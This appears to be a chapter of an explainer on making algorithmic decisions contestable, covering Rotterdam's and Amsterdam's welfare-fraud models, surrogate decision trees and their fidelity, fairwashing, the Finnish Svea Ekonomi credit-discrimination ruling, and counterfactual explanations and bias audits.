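Data documentation would often be the best explanation an adviser could get. For Rotterdam, it would have shown how people got into the training records (random checks, anonymous tips, and sweeps of particular groups), that honest mistakes and deliberate fraud had the same label, and that the model learned about people under 27 from 52 cases. That last fact is easy to understand, and it gives a young person with a high score a good reason to ask for a review.

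The personal notice is harder to write. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports the advice of a five-member panel that included an ombudsman and a researcher from another ombudsman's office. The panel compared two kinds of notice. With boosted trees, the city could only tell people how many trees had selected them because of their age and how many because of their housing. With a simpler method, it could tell them they were selected because their age falls within a given range and they have a certain type of housing. The panel found the boosted-tree notice too complex to be meaningful and thought it would make objecting practically impossible.

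The first notice is inaccurate because each tree only adds a number to the score, and none selects anybody. For a model like Rotterdam's, a truthful short notice could tell people that an algorithm selected them, what data it used, how to correct those data, and who had tested the system. To explain the score as well, the city would need either a simpler model, which the panel recommended, or a surrogate such as a small tree.

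### Cost, privacy, gaming and dependence on others

Disclosure of this kind takes a lot of time and effort. Feathers, in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, counts six years from the model's introduction to the full public account of it. Much of the effort went into obtaining files that already existed. The city's code even included a test for over-represented groups, which the city confirmed it had never run, although it did run similar ones. A duty to disclose such files would remove the struggle to obtain them, but experts would still have to be paid to analyse them.

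Privacy is a more serious problem, because the records covered debts, addiction and mental health. The journalists kept them in a secure location and planned to delete them after publication. They also generated artificial records with similar statistical patterns, which anyone can use to repeat the tests. Most results were similar, but in the simple comparison of the artificial records, men were slightly more likely than women to count as high risk, the reverse of the result from the real records. Representatives would therefore sometimes need supervised access to the real data.

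Authorities have also argued that people who know the criteria will game the system. HIIG's *Siri's evil sister* describes the same argument for SyRI, a national Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court struck down in 2020. DutchNews.nl (2020) reported that the judges criticised SyRI's secrecy because it made the system hard to check. In Rotterdam, the argument is weak for the inputs that mattered most, since nobody can change their age to avoid an investigation. It is stronger for inputs like missed appointments or the number of emails. But the city could disclose those to representatives in confidence, and a low score would not protect anyone from its random checks.

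The remaining objection is that people would depend on someone else to act for them. Feathers points out that there won't be an exposé for every algorithm, and that the information reaches people too late. In Michigan, a system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and ten years after its launch their lawyers still did not fully know how it worked. Permanent bodies with a right of access would be more reliable than journalists. Each person still needs their own notice, because an adviser can't help someone who doesn't know that an algorithm was involved.

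### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems by choosing a model that people could read. Its system, Smart Check, picked out new welfare applications that seemed worth investigating. It used an explainable boosting machine, as Lighthouse Reports found in a 2025 investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Such a model also adds up many small trees, but each tree uses only one item of data, or sometimes a pair. The software can then merge all the trees about one item into a single curve. Leaving pairs aside, the total is

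$$F(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

where $\beta_0$ is the same for everyone and each $f_i$ is the curve for one item. An applicant could read off exactly what each item added, and changing one item would not send them to a different set of questions, as it did with Sara.

The city found bias in its tests, revised the model and tried it on real applications. Some bias remained, including against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Pulitzer Center. City officials had also found it ineffective. The curves could show a woman how much each item had added to her score, but finding that women were at a disadvantage required comparing groups. The Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, gives September 2023 as the end date and still listed the system as out of use when the city last updated it in September 2025.

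Rotterdam also abandoned the planned successor to its original model. The city wanted a readable model and intended to train it only on people it had selected at random, so that old suspicions would not carry over. It stopped because it could not rule out that the inputs were related to nationality or origin. Neither city's reason for stopping was that its model was too hard to read. Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* that several of the major hazards they identify in the original Rotterdam system would have remained with an interpretable model.

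By 2023 Rotterdam was selecting people for investigation at random, so it could explain each selection completely and truthfully in one sentence.

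## Replacing a complex model with a small readable tree

Rotterdam could have kept its 500 trees and explained the scores with a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the original. Anna's bank may have sent her a surrogate without telling her it was one. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) built a surrogate for a system that predicts the risk of type 2 diabetes and tested whether people could read the surrogate.

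The system was a random forest, a tree ensemble whose trees vote. The trees differ because the software grows each one from a different random sample of the records and considers only a random selection of the data items at each question. Haddouchi and Berrado (2024), in *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models*, compare a forest to a committee that decides by consensus. They consider the building process easy to understand, but not the finished forest.

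This forest used more than 380 items of data about each of 578 patients, including age, past diagnoses and medicines. *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, a longer working paper by the same researchers (Bastani, Bastani and Kim), compares the forest's accuracy with that of simpler models. Given one random patient with diabetes and one without, the forest assigns the higher risk to the patient with diabetes 84% of the time, compared with 70% for an ordinary decision tree. That difference is the argument for keeping the forest and explaining it through a surrogate, rather than letting a simple model make the decision.

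### How the software builds the imitation

The usual way of growing a decision tree soon runs out of data. With about 400 patients to learn from, four rounds of even splits leave about 25 in each group, which is too few to choose the next question reliably. But a forest can label any patient, including an invented one, so Bastani and colleagues generated as many as they needed:

1. From the real records, the software estimates how patients' characteristics are distributed, so that it can draw invented patients who resemble real ones.
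2. It starts with a tree that has no questions and gives everyone the forest's most common result.
3. For each end of a branch, it draws 1,000 invented patients who would arrive there, runs them through the forest, and looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates high risk from low risk.
4. It adds the most useful of these questions to the tree and repeats step 3 for the two new ends.
5. It stops when the tree reaches a size fixed in advance.

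The software compares questions using the Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_y p_y^2$, where $p_y$ is the share of patients with label $y$. If the forest labels half of the 1,000 patients high risk, the impurity is $1 - 0.5^2 - 0.5^2 = 0.5$. Suppose a question about cholesterol divides them into two groups of 500, with 90% labelled high risk in one and 10% in the other. Each group then has an impurity of $1 - 0.9^2 - 0.1^2 = 0.18$, so the question reduces the impurity by 0.32. The software multiplies this reduction by the share of all patients who reach that point in the tree. A question that matters only to a small group therefore has to be very informative to be included in the tree.

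Bastani and colleagues prove that with enough invented patients, the result approaches the best tree that this step-by-step method can produce at the chosen size. Adding invented patients can therefore remove errors due to scarce data, but a tree of that size may still disagree with the forest.

### What trained readers could do with the tree

The researchers recruited 46 graduate students who had a background in machine learning and were familiar with programming. Each student answered five questions about an extracted tree with 31 nodes (15 branching points and 16 results) and five similar questions about a rule list that imitated the same forest in nine lines. A rule list is a series of if-then-else statements in which the first one that applies gives the result. One question was whether otherwise healthy people over 50 were at high risk according to the model. Another was which patients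 a hospital should choose for a stop-smoking programme if it wanted to reduce diabetes.

The students answered more accurately with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger than the rule list. They had particular trouble using the rule list for patients who take arthritis medicine. Its third line classifies these patients as low risk, so the later rules don't apply to them, but many students applied those rules anyway. Only 65% answered the question about these patients correctly, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree.

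These two questions were not identical, because the researchers had to adapt each one to its model. The result is still evidence that a shorter explanation is not always easier, and that trained readers can handle a tree with 15 questions. It is weak evidence about anyone else, because the researchers wrote the instructions for people with some familiarity with decision trees, and Bastani and colleagues call their participants "a highly specialized population". Some of the lay people Jin and colleagues interviewed found a tree with two questions confusing. The students were also looking up answers about groups of imaginary patients, not deciding whether a result about themselves was justified, and the researchers told them to ignore whether the model matched reality.

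The surrogate worked well for its intended readers, who were experts. In one part of the tree, patients over 50 with high cholesterol counted as high risk for diabetes unless their records also listed something else, such as a nail fungus, abdominal pain or an arthritis medicine. Three physicians found this odd, since a nail fungus does not protect against diabetes. They suspected that the patients with these other entries had recently seen a doctor and received advice on prevention. The researchers checked the records of 9,370 patients at other healthcare providers. Among people over 50 with high cholesterol, those who had not seen their provider in the past year had diabetes more often than those who had made one visit. A hospital that followed the forest might have ended preventive care for patients who were benefiting from it. A patient who received only their own path would have had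 little chance of noticing the problem.

### What fidelity measures

The usual test of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same result as the complex model. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, write this as

$$\text{fidelity}(c) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[\,c(x) = b(x)\,]$$

where $b$ is the complex model, $c$ is the surrogate and $X$ is the group of people used for the comparison. Each agreement counts as 1 and each disagreement as 0.

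The diabetes tree scored 0.94, while an ordinary tree and the rule list scored between 0.85 and 0.87. Bastani and colleagues used the same measure as for accuracy, so 0.94 means that the tree correctly ranks 94% of pairs in which the forest labels one patient high risk and the other low risk.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants and its surrogate tree agrees with its model in 95% of cases. The other 500 applicants get an explanation of a result they did not receive. For example, a refused applicant might follow the tree and arrive at "grant". The bank can find these 500 people by running every applicant through both models before it sends out any explanations, and it could then tell them that the surrogate does not fit their case.

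The other 9,500 have a problem that is harder to detect, because two models can reach the same result for different reasons. Suppose the bank's ensemble marks down applicants from certain neighbourhoods where most people moved in recently. A surrogate that uses years at the same address would refuse nearly the same people, so its fidelity would be high. Everyone it refused would read that they had not lived at their address long enough. Staying there longer would not help them, and they would never learn that their neighbourhood, a possible proxy for ethnic origin, had counted against them.

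In the diabetes study, the rule list and the tree disagree about a 45-year-old smoker with high cholesterol who takes no medicines. The rule list puts this patient at high risk, but the tree puts everyone aged 50 or under at low risk. Both imitate the same forest, so one of them is wrong about this patient and will misinform even a reader who understands it perfectly. Repeated runs of the same method also gave different trees. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest, using 2,000 invented patients at each step, an average of 52% of the questions and results matched at the same position in any two trees. With 20,000, the average was 67%.

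An overall fidelity figure can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. If 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants are recent immigrants and all 500 errors fall on them, fidelity is 50% for the immigrants and 100% for everyone else, but the bank can still report 95%. Something like this could easily happen by accident, because the software gives little weight to questions that matter only to small groups.

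### More questions, more faithfulness, fewer readers

Adding questions to a surrogate makes it more faithful but harder to read. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review of methods that adapt models to individual cases, treats the design of a surrogate as a balance between these two aims. With disagreement as the measure of unfaithfulness and the number of questions as the measure of complexity, the task is

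$$\min_{g}\ \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(g)\big) + \lambda \cdot \text{questions}(g)$$

where $g$ is the surrogate and $\lambda$ is the price of one more question. At $\lambda = 0.01$, a question is worth adding only if it corrects the result for more than 1% of people, which is 100 of the bank's 10,000 applicants. A question that would correct the result for 60 people stays out, however much it matters to them.

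In the diabetes study, fidelity improved as the tree grew, and the largest trees in that comparison had 16 ends. But participants found it difficult to reason about trees with more than 32 ends, which leaves little room to improve fidelity by growing the tree further. Yuan and colleagues observe that trees may have to grow so deep and large to imitate a complex model accurately that they defeat the purpose of having a surrogate. If all 382 items on each patient were yes-or-no questions, a tree could need as many as $2^{382}$ ends, or about $10^{115}$, to match a model perfectly.

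Real ensembles are less extreme. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns any forest or boosted ensemble into the smallest single tree that always gives the same result. Even that tree may be far too large for Anna to read.

A small surrogate may also lose the accuracy that was the reason for using a complex model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained surrogates to imitate neural networks that predict numbers. Some matched the networks closely but lost their accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases, the surrogates predicted real outcomes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. A bank that used such a surrogate to explain its decisions would be showing people a less accurate model than an ordinary readable one.

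### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Several recent proofs seem to show that a small tree cannot faithfully replace a complex model. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures the complexity of a model by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Any explanation that is much simpler than the model by this measure must give a different output for at least one possible input. But that input might describe an applicant who will never exist. An ensemble of 500 trees can also be simple by this measure. If all 500 together only compute the rule used by Anna's bank, a tree with three questions matches them on every input.

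Rao also estimates how fast a tree's error shrinks as the tree grows. For a model that uses $d$ items of data, the bound on the error is proportional to $|T|^{-1/d}$, where $|T|$ is the number of nodes. To halve the bound, the tree needs $2^d$ times as many nodes, which is 8 times as many with three items and 1,024 times as many with ten. The bound therefore favours models that use few items, whatever their internal structure.

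In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation people can understand, and complete faithfulness. In their inequality, a measure of the system's prediction errors plus the length of a completely faithful explanation cannot be much smaller than the complexity of the correct output. They conclude that rules for AI should assume that explanations are never completely faithful. That conclusion makes sense for chatbots and image generators, whose outputs are long. But a loan decision is a yes or a no, which takes about one bit, so the inequality sets practically no minimum length for explaining it.

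The most useful of these results for decision trees comes from Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*. They consider any model that gives a yes or a no, together with the set of simple questions that a tree may ask. Exactly one of three situations must hold, and loans can illustrate each:

- No tree gets close to the model in every population. For example, the model uses an applicant's savings, but the tree may ask only about debts.
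- A tree can get as close as anyone wants, but no fixed depth is enough for every population. An example is the bank that wants savings to exceed debts: the closer together people's two amounts are, the more questions an ordinary tree needs.
- Some fixed depth is enough for every population and any desired accuracy. The rule at Anna's bank needs a depth of three.

Faithfulness and comprehensibility therefore conflict for some models but not for others. Whether they conflict can also depend on how the designers phrase the tree's questions. If the tree can include the question of whether savings exceed debts, that one question replaces the whole series. A bank should at least try better questions before it says that its model is too complex for a faithful explanation.

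### Explaining one person's result instead

A surrogate that only has to be right about people like Anna can be simpler than one that has to be right about everyone. Rao proves a modest version of this. At any given level of complexity, the best local explanation has an error no larger than the worst error of the best global one, because a global explanation also covers people like Anna.

The best-known local method is LIME. It makes many altered copies of one person's data, runs them through the complex model and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model can be a small tree, but it usually gives each item of data a weight, which is a form of feature attribution.

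However, local surrogates are not always faithful. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compares three kinds on a diabetes dataset, where a score of 1 is a perfect match. An ordinary small tree, the most familiar format, scored 0.562, and a linear model scored 0.886. A neural decision tree, which combines the structure of a tree with the adjustable weights of a neural network, scored highest at 0.920, but it is harder to put in a letter to a patient.

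*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tested explanations on credit data by treating each one as a rule and checking whether the model gave the expected result to other people who fitted it. LIME's explanations had a false positive rate of about 20% on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, 16% on a German credit dataset and 3% on a third loan dataset. Explanations taken from the model's own rules had a rate of zero on all three, but a bank can offer these only if the model it uses to make decisions consists of rules.

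Local explanations also have the drawback, noted by Bastani and colleagues, that someone has to check them one at a time. The physicians found the problem with the nail fungus because they could see a whole group of patients in one drawing. A local surrogate is valid only in a neighbourhood of cases similar to the one it describes. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends stating how the developers defined that neighbourhood and what share of cases the local surrogates fit acceptably. Without that information, Anna can't tell whether her explanation still holds if her income rises by 50 euros or by 500.

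### Surrogates that make an unfair model look fair

Aïvodji and colleagues built misleading surrogates to show that a company could do the same. They call the practice fairwashing. Their complex models predicted whether people in the US census earned more than $50,000 a year, and whether offenders in Florida would reoffend within two years. They chose these datasets because of known gender bias in the census data and racial bias in the Florida records. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the positive result.

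Their software searches for short rule lists that minimise

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

where $K$ is the number of rules and $\beta$ sets how much weight the search puts on looking fair. Without the unfairness term, this is the ordinary way to look for a small, faithful surrogate. The search produces many candidates, and a dishonest company could show an auditor or a customer the one it likes best. Aïvodji and colleagues obtained rule lists that agreed closely with the unfair models and were considerably less unfair.

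A little arithmetic explains how both can be true. Suppose a bank approves 60% of men and 50% of women, and its surrogate has a fidelity of 95%:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Approved by the bank's model | 3,000 (60%) | 2,500 (50%) |
| Approved by the surrogate | 2,750 (55%) | 2,750 (55%) |
| Same result from both | 4,750 (95%) | 4,750 (95%) |

The surrogate wrongly refuses 250 men and wrongly approves 250 women, so the gap of ten percentage points disappears. With two groups of equal size, a surrogate that disagrees with the model in 5% of cases can hide a gap of up to 10 points, and one that disagrees in 10% of cases can hide up to 20.

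An explanation for one person is even easier to manipulate. Its fidelity is 1 if the surrogate gives that person's actual result and 0 otherwise, so a company can generate many rule lists that score 1 and send the one that looks most innocent. A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), cites research in which manipulated versions of LIME and SHAP, another popular method, understated how unfair a model was.

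A surrogate can also unintentionally hide unequal treatment. In the workshop paper *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), the researchers trained ten forests to predict students' grades from data that included gender, and extracted a small tree from each. Gender appeared in seven of the ten trees, always several questions down. The predictions of those seven forests for male and female students differed by an average of 0.49 points on a 20-point scale. For the other three forests, the average difference was still 0.25 points. A student given one of those three trees would have wrongly concluded that gender played no part.

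### Checks on a misleading surrogate

An auditor who runs the real model can avoid this mistake. The researchers knew about the 0.25 points because they had measured the effect of gender directly in the forests. The journalists in Rotterdam found unequal treatment by scoring people with the city's own model. In the bank example, an auditor would need only the actual approval rates to see the gap between men and women that the surrogate does not show. Those rates would not settle whether the gap is justified.

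Reporting fidelity separately for each group is a weaker safeguard. It would expose the surrogate that is right about only half of recent immigrants, but not the gap in the table, where fidelity is 95% for both men and women. A useful report would also have to give the number of people in each group whom the surrogate wrongly approves and the number it wrongly refuses.

Anna would benefit more from a figure for her own branch. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying decision trees, gives a fidelity for the end of each branch of a surrogate tree, which is the estimated probability that the complex model gives the same result to people who arrive there. A bank could print that number beside the explanation and warn applicants when it is low. The number would still measure only whether the results agree, so Anna could not learn from it whether her loans or her neighbourhood had decided her case.

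Regulators could also test the reasons if they had access to the model the bank uses. They could change one item at a time, such as the number of loans, and check whether the model responds as the surrogate predicts. Proving that a small tree and an ensemble agree on every possible applicant is much harder. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* classes this problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. But a sample is enough for most purposes. If the true agreement is 95%, a random sample of 1,000 decisions will usually give an estimate within about 1.5 percentage points.

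The regulator should choose that sample, because a company can tune its surrogate to the people it expects an auditor to check. The sample should also include past decisions and the explanations applicants received at the time. A bank that sent applicants last year's tree, or a tree made to look good, would then have to account for the differences between its explanations and its decisions.

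## The Finnish loan refusal and explanations of what would have changed the result

A bank can give a counterfactual explanation without building a surrogate model. It changes some of a person's data, runs the altered data through the model that made the decision, and reports whether the result changes. Explanations like this were central to a Finnish discrimination case. In July 2015 a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him, although he had no record of missed payments. An investigation showed that the company would have accepted him if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

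### How the scoring worked

AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* gives the fullest account of the case. The company checked its own records, a register of payment defaults, and a score from an outside provider. The man's records were clean, so the company refused the loan because of his score. The provider had calculated how common bad credit histories were in groups defined by sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence, and gave fewer points to members of groups where they were more common. The company did not ask about the man's income or look into his finances.

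With invented numbers and a pass mark of 80, his score might have looked like this:

| Item | His group | Points | Other group | Points | His total with the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Man | 20 | Woman | 26 | 81 |
| Mother tongue | Finnish | 22 | Swedish | 27 | 80 |
| Residence | Rural | 15 | Urban | 21 | 81 |
| Age | Thirties | 18 | Fifties | 22 | 79 |

His real total is 75, five points short. Changing any one of the first three items would get him the loan, so "because you are a man" and "because you speak Finnish" are equally true explanations of the refusal. In the real case, Asghari and colleagues report that an urban address would also have changed the result, while AlgorithmWatch mentions only sex and language.

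### How the facts came out

When the man asked for reasons, the company first replied that it did not have to give any. It then said it had relied on a statistical score, and conceded that such a score might seem unfair to an applicant because it could differ a lot from his own circumstances. He complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, a public official who investigates such cases.

Early on, the dispute was only about the applicant's address. According to the Finnish news outlet MTV Uutiset, the complaint was that the company had refused him credit because many people in his area could not pay their debts. The ombudsman said that the company had admitted making no individual assessment. The company's country manager, Pasi Väre, denied this and blamed a misunderstanding, possibly due to poor communication with the customer. The report does not give sex or language as a reason for the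 refusal. If the man had accepted the explanation about his address, which was probably true but incomplete, he would not have learned that his sex and language were also factors.

The ombudsman investigated for more than a year, failed to reach a settlement and took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. On 21 March 2018 the tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros, which the company would have to pay only if it continued the practice. MTV Uutiset reported that the company had six months to comply. The company announced an appeal but never filed one.

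In a statement published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, then-ombudsman Kirsi Pimiä called it the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending. Pimiä added that other lenders were believed to use similar scores. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, later cited the decision in a warning to banks and told them they remain responsible for their lending criteria even when they buy the score from someone else.

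### Why the tribunal ruled against the company

The tribunal accepted that a lender may check whether customers are likely to repay, but said the check has to concern the applicant's own credit history, income and assets. A lender may not, in its view, rely solely on a model of how other people behave. It said the company should have considered facts including the man's debts, his expenses and whether his job was permanent. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024) quote the tribunal's reasoning at length in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*.

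The tribunal then examined the factors the company did use. EU law already barred the use of sex as a risk factor in financial services. Scoring people by first language would lead to "segregation on ethnic lines", and speakers of minority languages other than Swedish fared even worse. The company had not shown that general data about an area proved anything about an individual resident's ability to pay. Age could be acceptable in some assessments of young people, but not in the way the company had used it.

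The company's figures may well have been right, since AlgorithmWatch writes that men default more often than women. But an accurate average was not a defence, and this affects how much a counterfactual explanation can prove.

### How software finds the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their method looks for altered data $x'$ that solve

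$$\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the person's real data, $f(x')$ is the model's output for the altered data, $y'$ is the output the person wanted, and $d$ is the distance between the real and the altered data. The first term penalises an output that differs from $y'$, with $\lambda$ setting how much that difference counts, and the second term penalises any change to the data.

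For the distance, they suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical person is from the middle value of item $k$. Dividing by it puts euros and years on a common scale. Adding up plain differences, rather than their squares, tends to produce explanations that change only a few items.

The search then goes as follows:

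1. The software starts from a random point with a low $\lambda$.
2. It adjusts $x'$ in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the total.
3. If the output is still too far from $y'$, it raises $\lambda$ and goes back to step 2.
4. It repeats the search from other starting points, because different starts can lead to different explanations.

Step 2 works only if the output changes gradually. A decision tree's output jumps from "refuse" to "grant", so the software has to try changes directly. Freiesleben and colleagues tested every change to a single item, using values that occurred in their data, and kept the nearest one that reversed the result. They note that most methods rely on shortcuts and find a close change, but not necessarily the closest.

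Anna earns 2,100 euros, has lived at her address for five years and has two loans. In this example, the typical applicant differs from the median by 600 euros in income, four years at an address and one loan. The output is 0 for a refusal and 1 for a grant. If Anna's data stay the same, the distance is 0 and the total is $\lambda(0-1)^2 = \lambda$. With one loan fewer, the output is 1, so the total is just the distance, which is also 1. The altered data therefore have the lower total when $\lambda$ is above 1. No change to her income or time at her address reverses the refusal unless her loans also change, so one loan fewer is the closest counterfactual.

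The applicant with Anna's income and loans but only one year at the same address needs one loan fewer and also either 400 euros more income or two more years at the address. The distances are $1 + 400/600 \approx 1.67$ and $1 + 2/4 = 1.5$, so the software recommends staying at the address. If the typical applicant's time at an address were only two years from the middle value, the second distance would be 2 and the software would recommend earning more. Both recommendations are true of the model, but the choice between them depends on how long other people have lived at their addresses, which has little to do with whether this person can more easily find a better job or wait.

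The distance formula also fails for the items that mattered in Finland. For a yes-or-no item such as "mother tongue is Swedish", more than half of the applicants share one answer, so the typical deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. The designers then have to choose the distance between a Finnish speaker and a Swedish speaker. If they choose a large number, the search will rarely return language as the explanation.

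### Advice to the applicant and tests for discrimination

Advice for recourse should concern things people can change. Huang and Grote give the example of telling a rejected job applicant that being three years younger would have led to an interview, which is useless as advice. Designers of recourse software therefore often exclude characteristics people can't change, such as age, from the search.

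If Svea Ekonomi had used software of this kind, it would have excluded sex, age and mother tongue. The man's payment record was already clean, and the company had never asked for his income, so only his address was left. The software would have advised him to move to a town or, if its designers also treated addresses as fixed, given no advice. Either way, the company could have answered truthfully without revealing that it marked him down for being a man who spoke Finnish. If a company had to tell people when nothing they could change would have made a difference, they would at least have a reason to ask what had affected the decision.

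A test for discrimination needs the traits that recourse software leaves out. The tester changes only a protected characteristic and checks whether the result changes. Huang and Grote argue that one explanation can't be expected to serve both recourse and discrimination testing, because the traits on which a decision must not depend are mostly ones that people can't easily change.

They also argue that a person may rely on any change that would have reversed the decision, even if it isn't the smallest. In their example, Kenji would have got a job if he had one more year of experience, which the software counts as the smallest change. He would also have got it if he had been white. The employer can truthfully tell him that another year of experience would have been enough, but he is still entitled to object that he would have got the job if he were white. They borrow the term "explanation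 hacking" for choosing whichever true explanation suits the decision-maker.

Testing one characteristic at a time may not be enough. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her sex or only her race were different, but accept a white man. With the four characteristics in the Finnish case and one alternative for each, there are $2^4 - 1 = 15$ combinations to test, and the number roughly doubles with each added characteristic. Huang and Grote consider this a serious burden, but it seems a small one for a lender, since running a scoring model 15 times takes almost no time. It is harder to decide which combinations to look at and what a changed result means in law.

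### Why changing sex or language alone can miss discrimination

The Finnish test worked because the score included sex and language. If the company had removed both but kept place of residence, changing the man's mother tongue would have had no effect. The company would then have passed the test even if it gave fewer points to areas where few people speak Swedish. Finland's Swedish speakers live mainly along the coast, so an address would still carry some information about language. Early in the case, the ombudsman had raised a similar concern, that scoring by address could lead to indirect discrimination by ethnic origin.

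To detect a proxy, the tester would have to change the address as well. But it is not obvious where this man would live if his mother tongue were Swedish, or what job he would have if he were a woman. Any answer depends on assumptions about how the characteristic has shaped the rest of his life.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, measured how much bias can remain after such a test. Barach trained a model on US census data to predict high incomes, as a stand-in for software that screens job applicants. The data included sex, race and whether a person was over 40. For each person, the test replaced these three items with fixed values meant to represent the favoured groups, and flagged the decision if the result changed.

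The model selected women at 7.8% of the rate at which it selected men. When Barach replaced every flagged result with the result of the test, the figure rose to 44.9%, still far below the 80% that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. Education and weekly working hours accounted for the remaining gap, because both are correlated with sex. Barach treats both as legitimate criteria, so the gap does not prove discrimination, but a model that passes the test may still discriminate.

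The study's results are more encouraging for finding individual cases. By checking the 5% of decisions with the largest changes in score, reviewers would find 55% of the people who had lost out because of the three characteristics. If they reviewed members of disadvantaged groups instead, they would find 6%. Barach also measured what share of each score came from protected characteristics, as feature attribution might. This was worse than chance at identifying the changed decisions, because even a large share makes no difference to someone far from the pass mark.

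The breakdown of reasons was less reliable than the test. One applicant scored 28.1 and would have scored 66.3 with the three items replaced. The breakdown attributed 9.83 points to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race, which accounts for only about 21.5 points of the 38-point difference. It came from a simple approximation of the model, whereas the two scores came from the model itself.

The law also treats the two situations differently. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* describes the Finnish ruling as one of direct discrimination on several grounds. Sargeant and Magnusson explain that in British law, which they consider similar, direct discrimination generally has no defence. Direct discrimination includes using an exact proxy, such as a state pension age that differs for men and women. An address is a looser proxy, so using it would normally be indirect discrimination, which a lender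 can defend by showing that it is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Finding a proxy, whether with a test like Barach's or by comparing groups as the journalists did in Rotterdam, is therefore not enough by itself to show that a decision was unlawful.

### An error somewhere near the person

Most people who want to contest a refusal can't show discrimination. They think the lender misjudged them and they would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations do very little to prove this.

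Let $p(x)$ be the true probability that someone with data $x$ will repay, $\hat p(x)$ the model's estimate, and $\tau$ the bank's threshold for granting a loan. The bank should grant the loan if $p(x) > \tau$, but it can only check whether $\hat p(x) > \tau$. Its decision is mistaken when only one of these inequalities holds.

A counterfactual explanation describes an imaginary applicant who is very similar to the real one but gets the opposite result. The real applicant may feel that two such similar people deserve the same treatment. This isn't always true, since a bank can refuse someone aged 17 and accept someone aged 18 because only the adult can sign the contract. Even if the real and imaginary applicants do deserve the same treatment, that only means one of the two results is wrong, and it may be the imaginary applicant's.

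In an example adapted from their proof, a bank lends to people who are more likely than not to repay, but its model doubles the true probability for everyone in the lower half. An applicant with a true probability of 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is refused. An imaginary neighbour with 26% gets 52% and a loan. The two are similar, and both should be refused. The explanation has revealed a real error in the model, but the applicant gains nothing from it.

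Freiesleben and colleagues also found a case in a German credit dataset of 1,000 people. Their decision tree, 16 levels deep, refused someone who had asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have granted it if they had asked for 38 more. Asking for more money shouldn't help, so the tree is unreliable for applications close to this one. Still, both requests may have deserved a refusal. They picked this case because it had the closest counterfactual of all the refusals, so most applicants would get a less revealing one.

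The tree classified about 68% of people in the test data correctly and refused 26.4% of those with good credit. Since 70% of the people in the dataset had good credit, these figures imply that slightly more than half of its refusals were mistaken. An applicant who knew this would have a better reason to ask for a review than one who knew only about the 38.

The argument has little force in Anna's case, because her nearest counterfactual has one loan instead of two, and few people would say that a bank must treat those two applicants alike. The explanation helps her plan and notice if the bank has counted a loan she has already repaid, but it gives her no reason to think that the bank is wrong about people with two loans.

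### Evidence that counts against the decision itself

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they think should lead a bank to reverse a decision by its own standards.

Equally good models may disagree about the applicant. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random number that starts the process, and other choices would have produced other models of about the same quality. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse Anna while 40 accept her. If she deserves the loan, 60 models are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, 40 are. So the chance that a model picked at random gets her case wrong is at least 40%:

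$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge \min\{P(\text{grant}),\,P(\text{refuse})\}$$

This assumes that her data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used. The bank would also have to choose the models without looking at her data, since otherwise it could pick 100 that give the same result. Agreement among the models doesn't prove that the decision is right, because they may all share the same mistake. In Finland, 100 models trained on the same group averages might well all have rejected the man's application.

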